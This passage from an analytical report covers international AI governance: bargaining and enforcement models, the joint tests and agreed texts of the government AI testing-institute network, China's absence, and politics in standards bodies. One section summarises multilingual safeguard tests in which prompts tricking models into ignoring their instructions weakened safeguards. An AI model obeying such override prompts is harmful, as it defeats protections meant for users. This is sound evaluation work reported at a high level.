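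### Power over the choice of rule

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power matters most in coordination problems. Other scholars had concentrated on cheating and on the information that helps states prevent it. Krasner found that in global communications, states usually agreed on what they wanted to avoid, such as radio interference, but fought over which efficient rule to adopt. A rule is efficient if no alternative would make one state better off without making another worse off. Economists call the set of efficient outcomes the Pareto frontier, and in the protocol game both P and Q are on it.

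In Krasner's cases, states divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict before the 1970s and agreed on telecommunications rules with little conflict before the 1980s. New technologies then gave some states new interests and new bargaining strength, and those states reopened both sets of rules. Relative power largely decided the results. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the Earth, power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. They made no common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

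*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996) summarises several ways of using power that Krasner identified. A powerful state can exclude others from the talks or move first. If A commits itself to P and B believes it, B's best reply is P. A can also change the payoffs. If A threatens to withhold exports worth 2 to B unless B gives up Q, an agreement on Q is worth only 1 to B, so B now prefers P as well.

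A state can also get its preferred standard by credibly threatening to walk away. If A's home market is so large that using P alone is worth 2.5 to it, A would rather have no agreement than adopt Q, and P becomes the only possible deal. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games of this kind to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think. A rule can therefore be voluntary, stable and better for everyone than no rule, and still reflect one party's power.

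Weaker states have some leverage through institutions. At the International Telecommunication Union, each state had one vote, so richer countries couldn't ignore developing countries when dividing up satellite orbits, though developing countries couldn't be sure of winning. Hasenclever and his co-authors also describe a book-length study by Kai-Uwe Schrogl, who found that fairness principles gave developing countries something to unite around. But he concluded that reform would have failed if their material position hadn't also improved.

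Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe agree that product standards create winners and losers. The stakes can be large when big buyers insist on compliance, as *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) points out. But Mattli and Büthe argued in 2003 that the advantage in bodies such as ISO and IEC depends on how well a country's national standards system fits the international one, not on its market size or diplomatic strength. A good fit helps because the country's companies hear about new projects early and speak through a single channel. European systems tend to fit well. The American system has many competing standards organisations, so American companies often arrive late or divided.

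This seriously challenges Krasner, whose account implies that the United States should do better. The two views may apply to different situations. A state can threaten to restrict exports or market access when its leaders care about the result, but few leaders follow the drafting of product standards, so organisation matters more there. Mattli and Büthe also rely heavily on surveys in which companies report their own influence, mostly over products much older than frontier models. The American disadvantage could be smaller in AI, because an American body manages the main international committee.

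Rivalry makes cooperation harder in both games. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states care about relative gains (how much they gain compared with others) because a partner might later use its advantage against them. If each state subtracts a fraction w of the other's payoff from its own, protocol P is worth 2 − 3w to B. When w is above two-thirds, B prefers no common protocol to P, and A likewise prefers none to Q. In the restraint game, dᵏ must be at least (1 + 2w)/(2 + w). This threshold is 0.5 without rivalry and 0.8 when w is one-half.

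Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979 and produced six codes on barriers other than tariffs. As Hasenclever and colleagues report, he found that the codes on technical barriers and government procurement worked badly in the 1980s because the European Community feared losing ground to the United States and Japan in important technologies. The Community would still have gained from both codes in absolute terms. If Grieco is right, having a technical subject didn't keep those agreements from working badly, even among military allies.

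The political scientist James Fearon disputes this reading. He sees little evidence that Europeans feared threats or extortion rather than just wanted a better deal for their companies. It is easier to believe that the United States and China fear military use of AI, so Grieco's argument may fit frontier models better than it fit trade.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses the two games to classify standards. Interoperability standards pose coordination problems, and standards that limit physical harm pose prisoner's dilemmas. Each kind calls for a different mix of private and public governance. The difference between the games helps explain why companies adopt interoperability standards more readily.

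The division between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas works less well for a whole negotiation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objected to treating the two as alternatives, because most agreements involve both. States that want to restrain an AI race first have to choose among many possible limits, each of which favours someone. They then face the temptation to break the limit they chose.

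Fearon's model therefore has two phases. States hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they chose. For the payoffs used here, his condition for an enforceable deal reduces to the same dᵏ ≥ 1/2. The condition also implies that lopsided deals are harder to enforce when the parties are equally powerful. For example, if restraint gave A 3.5 and B 2.5, B would keep its promise only if dᵏ were at least 0.75.

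Fearon's main result is that a long future can make states bargain harder. A state that expects to live with a rule for decades has more to gain from getting its preferred version, and a patient state minds the wait less. For enforcement, Fearon accepted earlier scholars' argument that a long future helps cooperation because retaliation then matters more.

Applying his model to the protocol game shows the size of the effect. Let r be the yearly discount rate, which is lower for a more patient state. If B concedes at a steady rate h, waiting gives A an expected gain of h/r per year, because winning is worth an extra 1 per year from then on. While it waits, A forgoes the 2 per year it would get by conceding now. The gain and loss balance when h = 2r. The same is true for B, so the combined rate of concession is 4r and the average wait is 1/(4r). That is two and a half years at a discount rate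 of 10 per cent, and five years at 5 per cent. Each state expects to do no better than if it had conceded on the first day, because the expected loss from delay cancels the expected gain from winning.

In the restraint game, halving the discount rate also means that an agreement can hold even if violations take twice as long to detect. Patience therefore makes a promise of restraint more believable, but it can also keep states from agreeing on the terms.

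This result is limited because the model has other solutions with shorter waits and allows only two deals. Real negotiators can split the difference, accept both protocols for a time or bring in a second issue. Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer when states can make any offer. They might agree at once, or they might still delay to show how little they need a deal. He also notes that talks can drag on because the subject is complicated or leaders need time to win support at home.

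Fearon also argues that scholars mostly observe serious negotiations where enforcement looked manageable. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have little reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague or not meet at all. In the negotiations that scholars do observe, the visible disagreement is therefore mostly about terms. For example, Fearon cites a study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn that found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the talks. That doesn't show that such fears are rare, since governments may have avoided promises they couldn't trust. Similarly, technical bodies may succeed partly because they receive easier issues.

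### What changes with AI

Negotiators can't use 0.79 as a real threshold, because nobody can measure the payoffs of an AI race. The direction of the effects is more reliable. Faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain, a lasting head start makes it harder, and a shared protocol needs much less enforcement than a limit on development. The main complications are the number of states, the role of companies, uncertainty about payoffs and how quickly technical rules become outdated.

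A common protocol becomes more valuable as more states adopt it, because each can use the others' results, but an agreement to show restraint becomes more likely to break down as more states join. If each of two states has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise, both keep it about 90 per cent of the time. With ten such states, the chance that all keep it is about 60 per cent. If a state retaliates against a breach by racing, it also hurts the states that kept their word.

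But a small group may be enough to start. The political scientist Russell Hardin, cited in the survey by Hasenclever and colleagues, argues that the total number of states matters less than the smallest number that would gain by cooperating among themselves. Each member of a small group also knows that its own departure could end the deal. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so restraint could begin with them, though it would weaken if developers elsewhere caught up.

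Both games fit AI agreements less well when companies are involved, because in the games the state that makes the promise also carries it out, and governments don't train most frontier models. A government may not know what its own companies are doing, and a foreign government has even less access to them. If the home government needs two periods to notice a breach and its partner needs another two to learn of it, k is 4 and d must be at least 0.84. The partner also has to decide whether the government was at fault for the company's breach. Verification inside companies therefore matters even when the agreement is between states.

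Companies and expert groups also complicate the choice of protocol, because they can write their own. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that overlapping documents from industry groups and government institutes are one reason for the low adoption of international AI standards. A state or company with a dozen similar documents to choose from may wait to see which one others adopt. We can still conclude that nobody leaves a protocol once it is settled, but we can infer little from this about how long settling will take.

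Uncertainty about payoffs affects the restraint game most. If a government believes that racing alone would be worth 6 instead of 4, dᵏ must be at least 0.75. If it fears disaster and values mutual racing at 0 instead of 2, the formula requires only that dᵏ be at least 0.25. But if its rival started racing, it would get 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so its threat to join in is no longer believable. Governments that take the danger seriously may therefore need another response to a breach, such as sanctions or export limits. In the protocol game, uncertainty can be useful because a state that can't tell which protocol will favour it has less reason to hold out.

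Rules about AI also become outdated quickly. In Fearon's model, states agree sooner when the gains from a deal will last only a short time, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. This suggests that negotiators should find it easier to agree on a test protocol with an expiry date than on one meant to last for decades, unless they expect later versions to build on it. Companies might hesitate to invest in a short-lived protocol, but a short life would do less harm to a protocol than to a limit on development, because the protocol needs little enforcement.

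The threat of retaliation deters states from breaking a promise of restraint only if they expect the agreement to last a long time. States could try to keep that deterrent while lowering the stakes of each negotiation by making the commitment permanent and reviewing its technical limits every year or two. Each review would reopen bargaining over the limits, but a state that broke the promise would still risk losing the whole agreement.

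## What governments' testing institutes have agreed

If states ever set limits on AI and review them every year or two, they will need tests whose results they all accept. Since November 2024, nine countries and the EU have worked on test methods through a network of government institutes. They have run three joint tests and published two agreed texts, which is quick by diplomatic standards, but neither text is binding.

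The idea for an international network came from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute founded it. The network still has its ten founding members, including the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya.

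### Why "safety" left the name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but it didn't explain why the name no longer includes "safety". It added that people adopt AI when they trust it, and that good measurement builds trust.

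MLex drew attention to the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. Neither offers a political motive, and the official statements don't link the new name to Washington, so any such link is an inference from related events. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that, among other things, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

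The new name also fits the institutes' earlier work. In their reports on both 2025 exercises, they said they cared more about how to test than about the scores.

### Three joint tests

The first exercise was a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. Testers ran it on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

The second tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The third covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. The network released the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has one strand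 on fraud and data leaks and another on hacking.

| | Second exercise: safeguards | Third exercise: fraud and data leaks | Third exercise: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one | Two open-source models |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 puzzles, ten attempts at each |
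| Graders | One AI judge, plus people | Two AI judges, plus people | Whether the agent solved the puzzle |
| Average result for each model | 85.1% and 73.7% of responses acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed | Choice of puzzle set mattered more than any setting |
| AI judge disagreed with people | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–41%, depending on judge and language | Not applicable |

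For the second exercise, the institutes translated English prompts about five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Singapore's institute ran the translated prompts on both models. Another model then labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language checked these labels, and their decisions determined the score.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, though all scored within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Prompts that tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions weakened safeguards the most, particularly in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 per cent for one model and about 14 per cent for the other.

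The AI judge was less reliable than its overall disagreement rate suggests. Japan's institute compared its verdicts with people's on 400 Japanese responses from each of two models. People found 111 of the 800 responses unacceptable, but the judge accepted 59 of those, more than half. The Japanese team still thought the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected a response that people had accepted. In a safety test, however, accepting a bad response is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one.

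Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright enforcement, and a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French grader thought it was detailed enough. Korea's four reviewers sometimes split, and reviewers occasionally reversed their own verdicts on a second look. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

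Japan also ran the Japanese tests itself. Trick prompts succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time against one model, so it resisted about 36 per cent of them. In Singapore's run, the weaker model resisted around 50 per cent in Japanese. Differences in method may explain the gap. The computing set-ups differed slightly, and Singapore's figure comes from human graders, while Japan seems to have graded its own run automatically.

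Agents in the third exercise scored much lower, but their scores reflect both unsafe behaviour and failure to complete tasks. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by failing to operate the tools, and in English, agents made execution errors on about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. Graders also had to judge hard cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

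Korea's institute changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and saw no significant effect on safety. The British, Australian and EU testers in the hacking strand found that a higher temperature made one of their two models worse at solving puzzles. The tests used different models and tasks, so both results could be right, but a tester who had seen only one might have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

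The hacking strand also showed why repetition matters. In one set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model was similarly inconsistent on 39. The result of a single attempt at any of these would have depended partly on luck. Yet the main language comparisons in both exercises come from one run per language. Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks.

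The members didn't share the work equally. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documented roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute graded responses in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but no document shows it running a model. This doesn't prove that it couldn't run one. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in this position has a say in the content of a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access the test depends on.

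The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the nine other members as participants in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues list the same nine for the third. However, the hacking strand used software from CAISI, the US body.

### What the members agree on

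The first agreed text, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came out in February 2026. It sets out eight points of consensus and five open questions. The table labels each one "method" if research could show which answer works better, and "policy" if the answer depends on whom a test should serve or protect, or on what to keep secret. Some of these labels are debatable.

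| Point | Status | Method or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the test is for before running it | Agreed | Method |
| Report methods so that others can repeat the test | Agreed | Method, until there are secrets to protect |
| Match the model's settings to the purpose of the test | Agreed | Method |
| Check the quality of the results | Agreed | Method |
| Describe each evaluation separately | Agreed | Method |
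| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Agreed | Policy, though mild: who the results are for |
| Make results robust and relevant outside the test | Agreed | Method |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Agreed | Both: whom to protect, and how to test for it |
| Whether to start from a theory of how harm would come about | Open | Both: which harms count, and how to model them |
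| What to put first when money and time are short | Open | Policy |
| What to publish and what to hold back | Open | Policy |
| How flexible report templates should be | Open | Both: easier comparison against the burden on testers |
| How to test whole AI systems as well as models | Open | Method |

Most of the agreed points are about method, and most of the unresolved ones involve policy. Transparency falls into both groups, because members agree that evaluators should explain their methods but not on what evaluators may withhold.

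The second text, from July 2026, is much more specific. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells testers to divide their questions into three separate groups, with a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Otherwise a tester may tune the set-up to the questions that produce the score. Testers should also check AI judges' scores against people's and run each question several times, both of which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

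The guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. The members left out tests of safeguards, although their own second exercise was about safeguards. They also left out tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of how much it helps a person carry out a task, and most of what is specific to agents. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so a tester could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a score is a reason to stop a release.

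Some of this work continues outside the agreed texts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes papers on the open questions that members wrote under their own names. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France wrote about priorities. Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), favours as much openness as possible, except for material such as test data on biological or cyber weapons. After their Seoul meeting in July, the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents.

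### Why this work moves

The network's members went from a list of principles to detailed guidance in about five months, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years. The comparison is unfairly favourable to the network, because a short guide needs far less checking than a standard that auditors will apply, but the way the network works also helps it move quickly.

The group has only ten members, most of them close partners of the United States, so it has few positions to reconcile. No member is a strategic rival that might gain from what the others reveal.

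The institutes' narrow mandate lets them set aside questions that would divide even friendly governments. In the second exercise, they named both models, one French and one American, but didn't reveal which scored 85.1 per cent and which scored 73.7 per cent, so neither government had to defend a national company and the testers could still compare methods.

The institutes can revise everything, so a mistake does little harm. In the second exercise, graders could see the AI judge's verdicts, which might have swayed them. For the third, Singapore's institute moved those verdicts to a separate sheet, and the testers added a second judge. A standards committee would have needed a formal revision to make these changes.

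Finally, no state takes on an obligation, so governments have nothing to ratify and don't need to ask how quickly they would detect a partner's breach. A member can also stay away without stopping the others, as the United States did in 2025.

American drafting probably helped as well. NIST noted that the consensus of February 2026 reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The network then built its July text on that guidance. The United States shaped the result by writing first, as Krasner's account of power would predict, but the other countries had little to lose by accepting it.

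### Is the agreement too shallow to matter?

Progress that places no duties on states may not be worth much. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states may mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The paper was a reply to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. It measures the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs more enforcement. On this view, a record of easy compliance may only show that states have avoided deep agreements.

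This argument is easy to make against the network. One of its eight points of consensus opens with "Evaluations should be done for a reason", which governments probably accepted already. The United States had already drafted much of the July guidance for its own purposes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the intended users are outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. The network's members haven't promised to change their own testing.

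The best reply is that a deep agreement, meaning one that changes behaviour a great deal, needs enforcement only when states are tempted to cheat. Choosing a shared test method is a coordination problem, which gives the institutes little reason to cheat, so the choice could change their behaviour a great deal without inspectors. The lack of enforcement therefore doesn't show that the agreement is shallow. Its depth depends on whether the institutes do anything differently, and to some extent they do. They translated over 6,000 prompts for the second exercise and learned how often an AI judge fails in languages that few developers check. Governments would need that kind of knowledge before they could verify any limit on models.

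This defends the network as a place to learn how to test, but it doesn't show that the members could agree on what should happen when a model fails. They would be tempted to break such an agreement, so Downs and his co-authors would expect it to need enforcement. Neither of the agreed texts calls for an institute to accept another's result instead of repeating the test, or for a government to hold back its own company's model because of a joint test. Either step would be a sign of deep cooperation.

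### China's absence

China isn't a member of the network, although it has some of the world's leading AI developers. When the network was still being planned, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compared three ways for the institutes to work on standards, each with a different role for China.

| Who takes part | China's place | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
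|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US partners | Outside | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | One of the two main parties | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee | One member among many | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

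The network is close to the first arrangement, with Kenya added and without separate seats for Germany and Italy. Fort expected such a group to manage safety thresholds because its members have similar values and tolerance for risk. Two years later, neither agreed text contains a threshold, and China's absence can't be the reason. The EU and the United States still set their thresholds separately, and the American one is secret. Fort was probably right that friendly governments could move quickly, but too hopeful about what they would do with that speed.

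Leaving China out also limits the tests. About 90 per cent of native Cantonese speakers live in south and southeast China, according to Vij and colleagues, but Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. That was a sensible choice for Canada, but the grades are little help in judging whether the same responses would be acceptable in Guangzhou.

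In 2024, Fort mentioned rumours that China might set up a counterpart to the foreign institutes. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has roughly that role. This gives the existing members a clearer partner to invite, but the American aim of countering authoritarian influence now makes an invitation less likely.

The second arrangement has progressed slightly. The new US–China incident channel resembles Fort's example of a suitable subject, but it connects governments, not testing institutes, and the two governments haven't announced a shared standard to go with it. Experts from both countries can still meet in SC 42, and the UN's scientific panel on AI draws its members from all regions.

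The July guidance is public, so Chinese testers can also use any part of it. Full Chinese membership would bring strategic rivalry into the network, which has so far avoided it. A single joint test with a Chinese institute, using public questions and an open-weight model, would be easier to arrange and would expose few secrets. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer in Mandarin.

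## How politics enters the standards bodies

Standards bodies such as SC 42, where Chinese and American experts meet, try to keep politics out by making delegates argue on technical grounds. A delegate can object that a metric is unreliable, but not that it offends her country's idea of justice. Politics still enters because some texts contain value judgements, some groups can't afford to attend, states can choose between rival bodies, and some laws depend on unfinished standards.

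### Values in technical language

The best evidence on values comes from Roberts and Ziosi, who asked their 50 experts whether international standards could make language models fairer. They chose experts with different stakes in the answer, including standards writers, members of rival consortia, and officials and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi mostly attribute views to "many" or "multiple" interviewees without giving counts, so their study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how many experts see them.

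The interviewees said that companies have little incentive to adopt the standards, that the committees are badly placed to settle questions of value, that some groups can't take part properly, and that the technology changes faster than the committees work.

The American four-fifths rule shows why values are hard to standardise. Under this rule of thumb, hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female applicants falls below that threshold, with a ratio of 76 per cent. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK under its equality laws.

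Roberts and Ziosi don't give the legal reasoning, and the claim is probably narrower than it sounds. British law allows an employer to calculate the ratio. But the employer may break the law if it changes its decisions to reach 80 per cent, because British law mostly forbids choosing a candidate for their sex or race, even to help an under-represented group. Reaching 80 per cent wouldn't protect the employer either, since British law sets no percentage above which a disadvantage is acceptable. An international committee could therefore agree on how to calculate the ratio, but not on how an employer should respond to the result.

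ISO and IEC avoided this dispute in a 2021 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the report treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with fairness. Experts from countries with different equality laws can agree on how to compare a model's error rates for men and women without first agreeing on what would be fair to either group.

But treating bias as inaccuracy also involves a choice. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women hold a qualification, and a model selects exactly those people. The model makes no errors, so by this definition it has no bias. Yet the women's selection rate is half the men's, far below the four-fifths threshold. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job needs the qualification and why fewer women have it, which error rates can't show. Measuring accuracy also requires correct answers to compare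 against. If those answers come from managers who favoured men, a model can score well by reproducing their decisions.

Language models make this harder because they produce text, while most existing standards were designed for older systems that sorted people into groups. When a chatbot makes every nurse in its stories a woman, it hasn't made a decision that an auditor can mark right or wrong.

The interviewees disagreed about whether standards bodies should address fairness at all. Many were sceptical, and one pointed out that the bodies developed around measurement, whereas fairness always depends on circumstances. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* raises the same concern about industry-led organisations with mostly technical experience. Other interviewees thought the bodies could give more general technical guidance without prescribing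 an ethical position. They have a point about measurement, but their guidance would leave others to resolve the argument about fairness.

### Who can afford to take part

SC 42 has grown from 35 participating countries and 15 observers in 2022 to 45 and 25, according to Roberts and Ziosi. One of their interviewees called AI standard-setting the most diverse process they had joined.

Each country has one vote, but the people who attend the meetings write the text over months or years before the vote. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Small companies face similar constraints, as do poorer countries, which send smaller delegations and often abstain.

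Because abstentions don't count, they also make it easier for the remaining members to block a draft. If all 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, 12 votes against are enough to stop it. If 15 of them abstain, eight are enough.

Companies have no vote in SC 42, but they can influence several countries' votes through the national committees that help decide them. Multiple interviewees said that some big technology companies place experts in more than one of these committees. A company with offices in ten countries can have its staff join ten committees, though they still have to persuade the other members of each one. It is unclear how often they succeed, because the standards bodies publish very little about who proposed or drafted a standard.

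The companies that influence SC 42 are mostly established ones. Interviewees described several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, as largely absent. Their models work without common standards, so they put their effort into faster groups that write standards-like documents. Corporate influence in SC 42 therefore comes mostly from companies other than the frontier developers, whose expertise the committee may well need.

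Some interviewees said that opening the process to more people also caused problems, because new participants, who couldn't attend regularly, reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed. The US standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have tried a less demanding method, collecting comments on drafts from a wider group and passing them to the committees. Some civil society interviewees doubted that anything short of full participation would give them real influence.

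Europe has similar arguments. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the European Commission about how transparent and inclusive its AI standards process is. The Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before publishing a reference to it. A public authority therefore makes the final decision, but only after the experts have made most of the choices. However, the consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning to the first standard written for the EU's AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), though the announcement gives no example of something ANEC changed.

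### Choosing a forum

A state that expects a slow or unfriendly reception in one standards body can take its proposal to another. In April 2024, the state-owned company China Telecom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a common benchmark, or set of tests, for foundation models to the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T. Developers train these models on broad data, and others adapt them to many tasks. ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024) lists the company and the ministry as its source. ITU-T approved the resulting standard, Recommendation F.748.44, on 16 March 2025, less than a year later.

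F.748.44 has two main parts. One sets out what a benchmark consists of, which is the capabilities to test, the datasets, the method and the tools. The other lists what testers should look for in a model: four abilities (understanding, generation, reasoning and knowledge), plus reliability and robustness. Testers can score the results automatically or by hand. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* adds that the datasets should include multiple-choice and subjective questions and cover different levels of difficulty.

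Reliability and robustness matter for safety, but none of the clause headings mentions harmful output, dangerous abilities or a pass mark. According to ITU's own summary, the text can help companies improve their models and users choose products, so it is closer to a guide for comparing models than to a limit on them.

Chinese institutions have led much of the work. Yuntao Wang, one of the four editors named in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute. For this document, ITU-T used its Alternative Approval Process, a quicker route for texts that members consider free of regulatory or policy implications. ITU's record for it lists no liaison with other standards bodies, but the record for a companion text on general assessment criteria, approved in December 2025,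 lists liaison with SC 42 and a committee of the engineering association IEEE.

The Chinese institute is now building on the standard. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that backers of F.748.44, which they bill as the first international standard of its kind, are turning it into a working test system. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAICT launched an initiative at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The initiative overlaps with the work of the network of AI institutes, which does not include China.

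Stokel-Walker also describes two ITU focus groups, on embodied AI and on the identity of AI agents, as new at the summit. The embodied AI group is slightly older, since its parent group agreed to it in February and ITU (2026) scheduled its first meeting for May. It covers AI in physical bodies, such as robots, but only in connection with multimedia technology. Its tasks include agreeing on terms, finding gaps in existing standards, and identifying criteria for performance, safety and reliability. Yuntao Wang chairs the group, with vice-chairs from South Korea and India. It planned its third meeting for October in Hangzhou, China.

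The agent group was new in July and planned to meet for the first time in Paris in November. As AI agents begin to make payments or run infrastructure for people, other systems will need to check whom an agent acts for and whether it can be trusted. ITU has asked the group for common definitions, designs for identity and trust systems, security benchmarks and a plan for future standards. The Chinese companies Huawei and China Mobile back the group, but so do the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

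Some people see a deliberate Chinese strategy. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chip company Broadcom and chairs the ITU-T study group on security, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said his friends in China "have planned it". Stokel-Walker makes the stronger claim that China has recognised standards bodies as the place where governance happens when treaties are not an option. The history of F.748.44 fits this view, since a ministry helped to propose it and a state-backed institute now promotes tests based on it.

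The other explanation is simply that Chinese experts attend. Any expert from an ITU member country can join the embodied AI group for free, and Taddei complained about Western absence as much as Chinese planning. In SC 42, China has more than 100 registered experts, who lead two of the five working groups and have led the publication of six standards, according to *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. China also accepts standards from abroad, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to export its own rules. SESEC's earlier *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes how a working group of China's own AI committee had adopted the ISO/IEC texts on terminology and management systems, and planned to give priority to adopting others.

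The two explanations overlap, because sending 100 experts takes money and planning, but they lead to different advice for other countries. If China gains influence mainly because others stay away, Western governments and companies could reduce it by attending. If China chooses forums strategically, it could respond to their attendance by moving work to a body where it is stronger. The choice of ITU-T for F.748.44 doesn't show which explanation is right, since a telecommunications company would naturally take a proposal there. There is also no good evidence that the standard favours Chinese models. China clearly has a plan to take part, but there is much less evidence that it has shaped the content of AI standards in its favour.

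The United States exerts influence through different channels. It has a role in managing SC 42, and NIST also writes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with interested groups and offers to standards bodies. Writing first gives the United States influence, as it did in the network of AI institutes, so this is also a strategy, even if Americans wouldn't usually call it one. But Washington doesn't always give NIST the lead. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models gave NIST only a consultative role and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge.

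### Law that waits for a standard

Companies expected to use European standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so when the experts writing those standards finished late, legislators postponed much of the law.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems under the planned AI Act. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The request, which the Commission recalls in its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, came more than a year before the Act became law. The bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, therefore began work while legislators were still changing the text its standards were meant to support. The committee missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025.

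| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| 10 September 2025 | Public enquiry on the first standard, EN 18286, is due |
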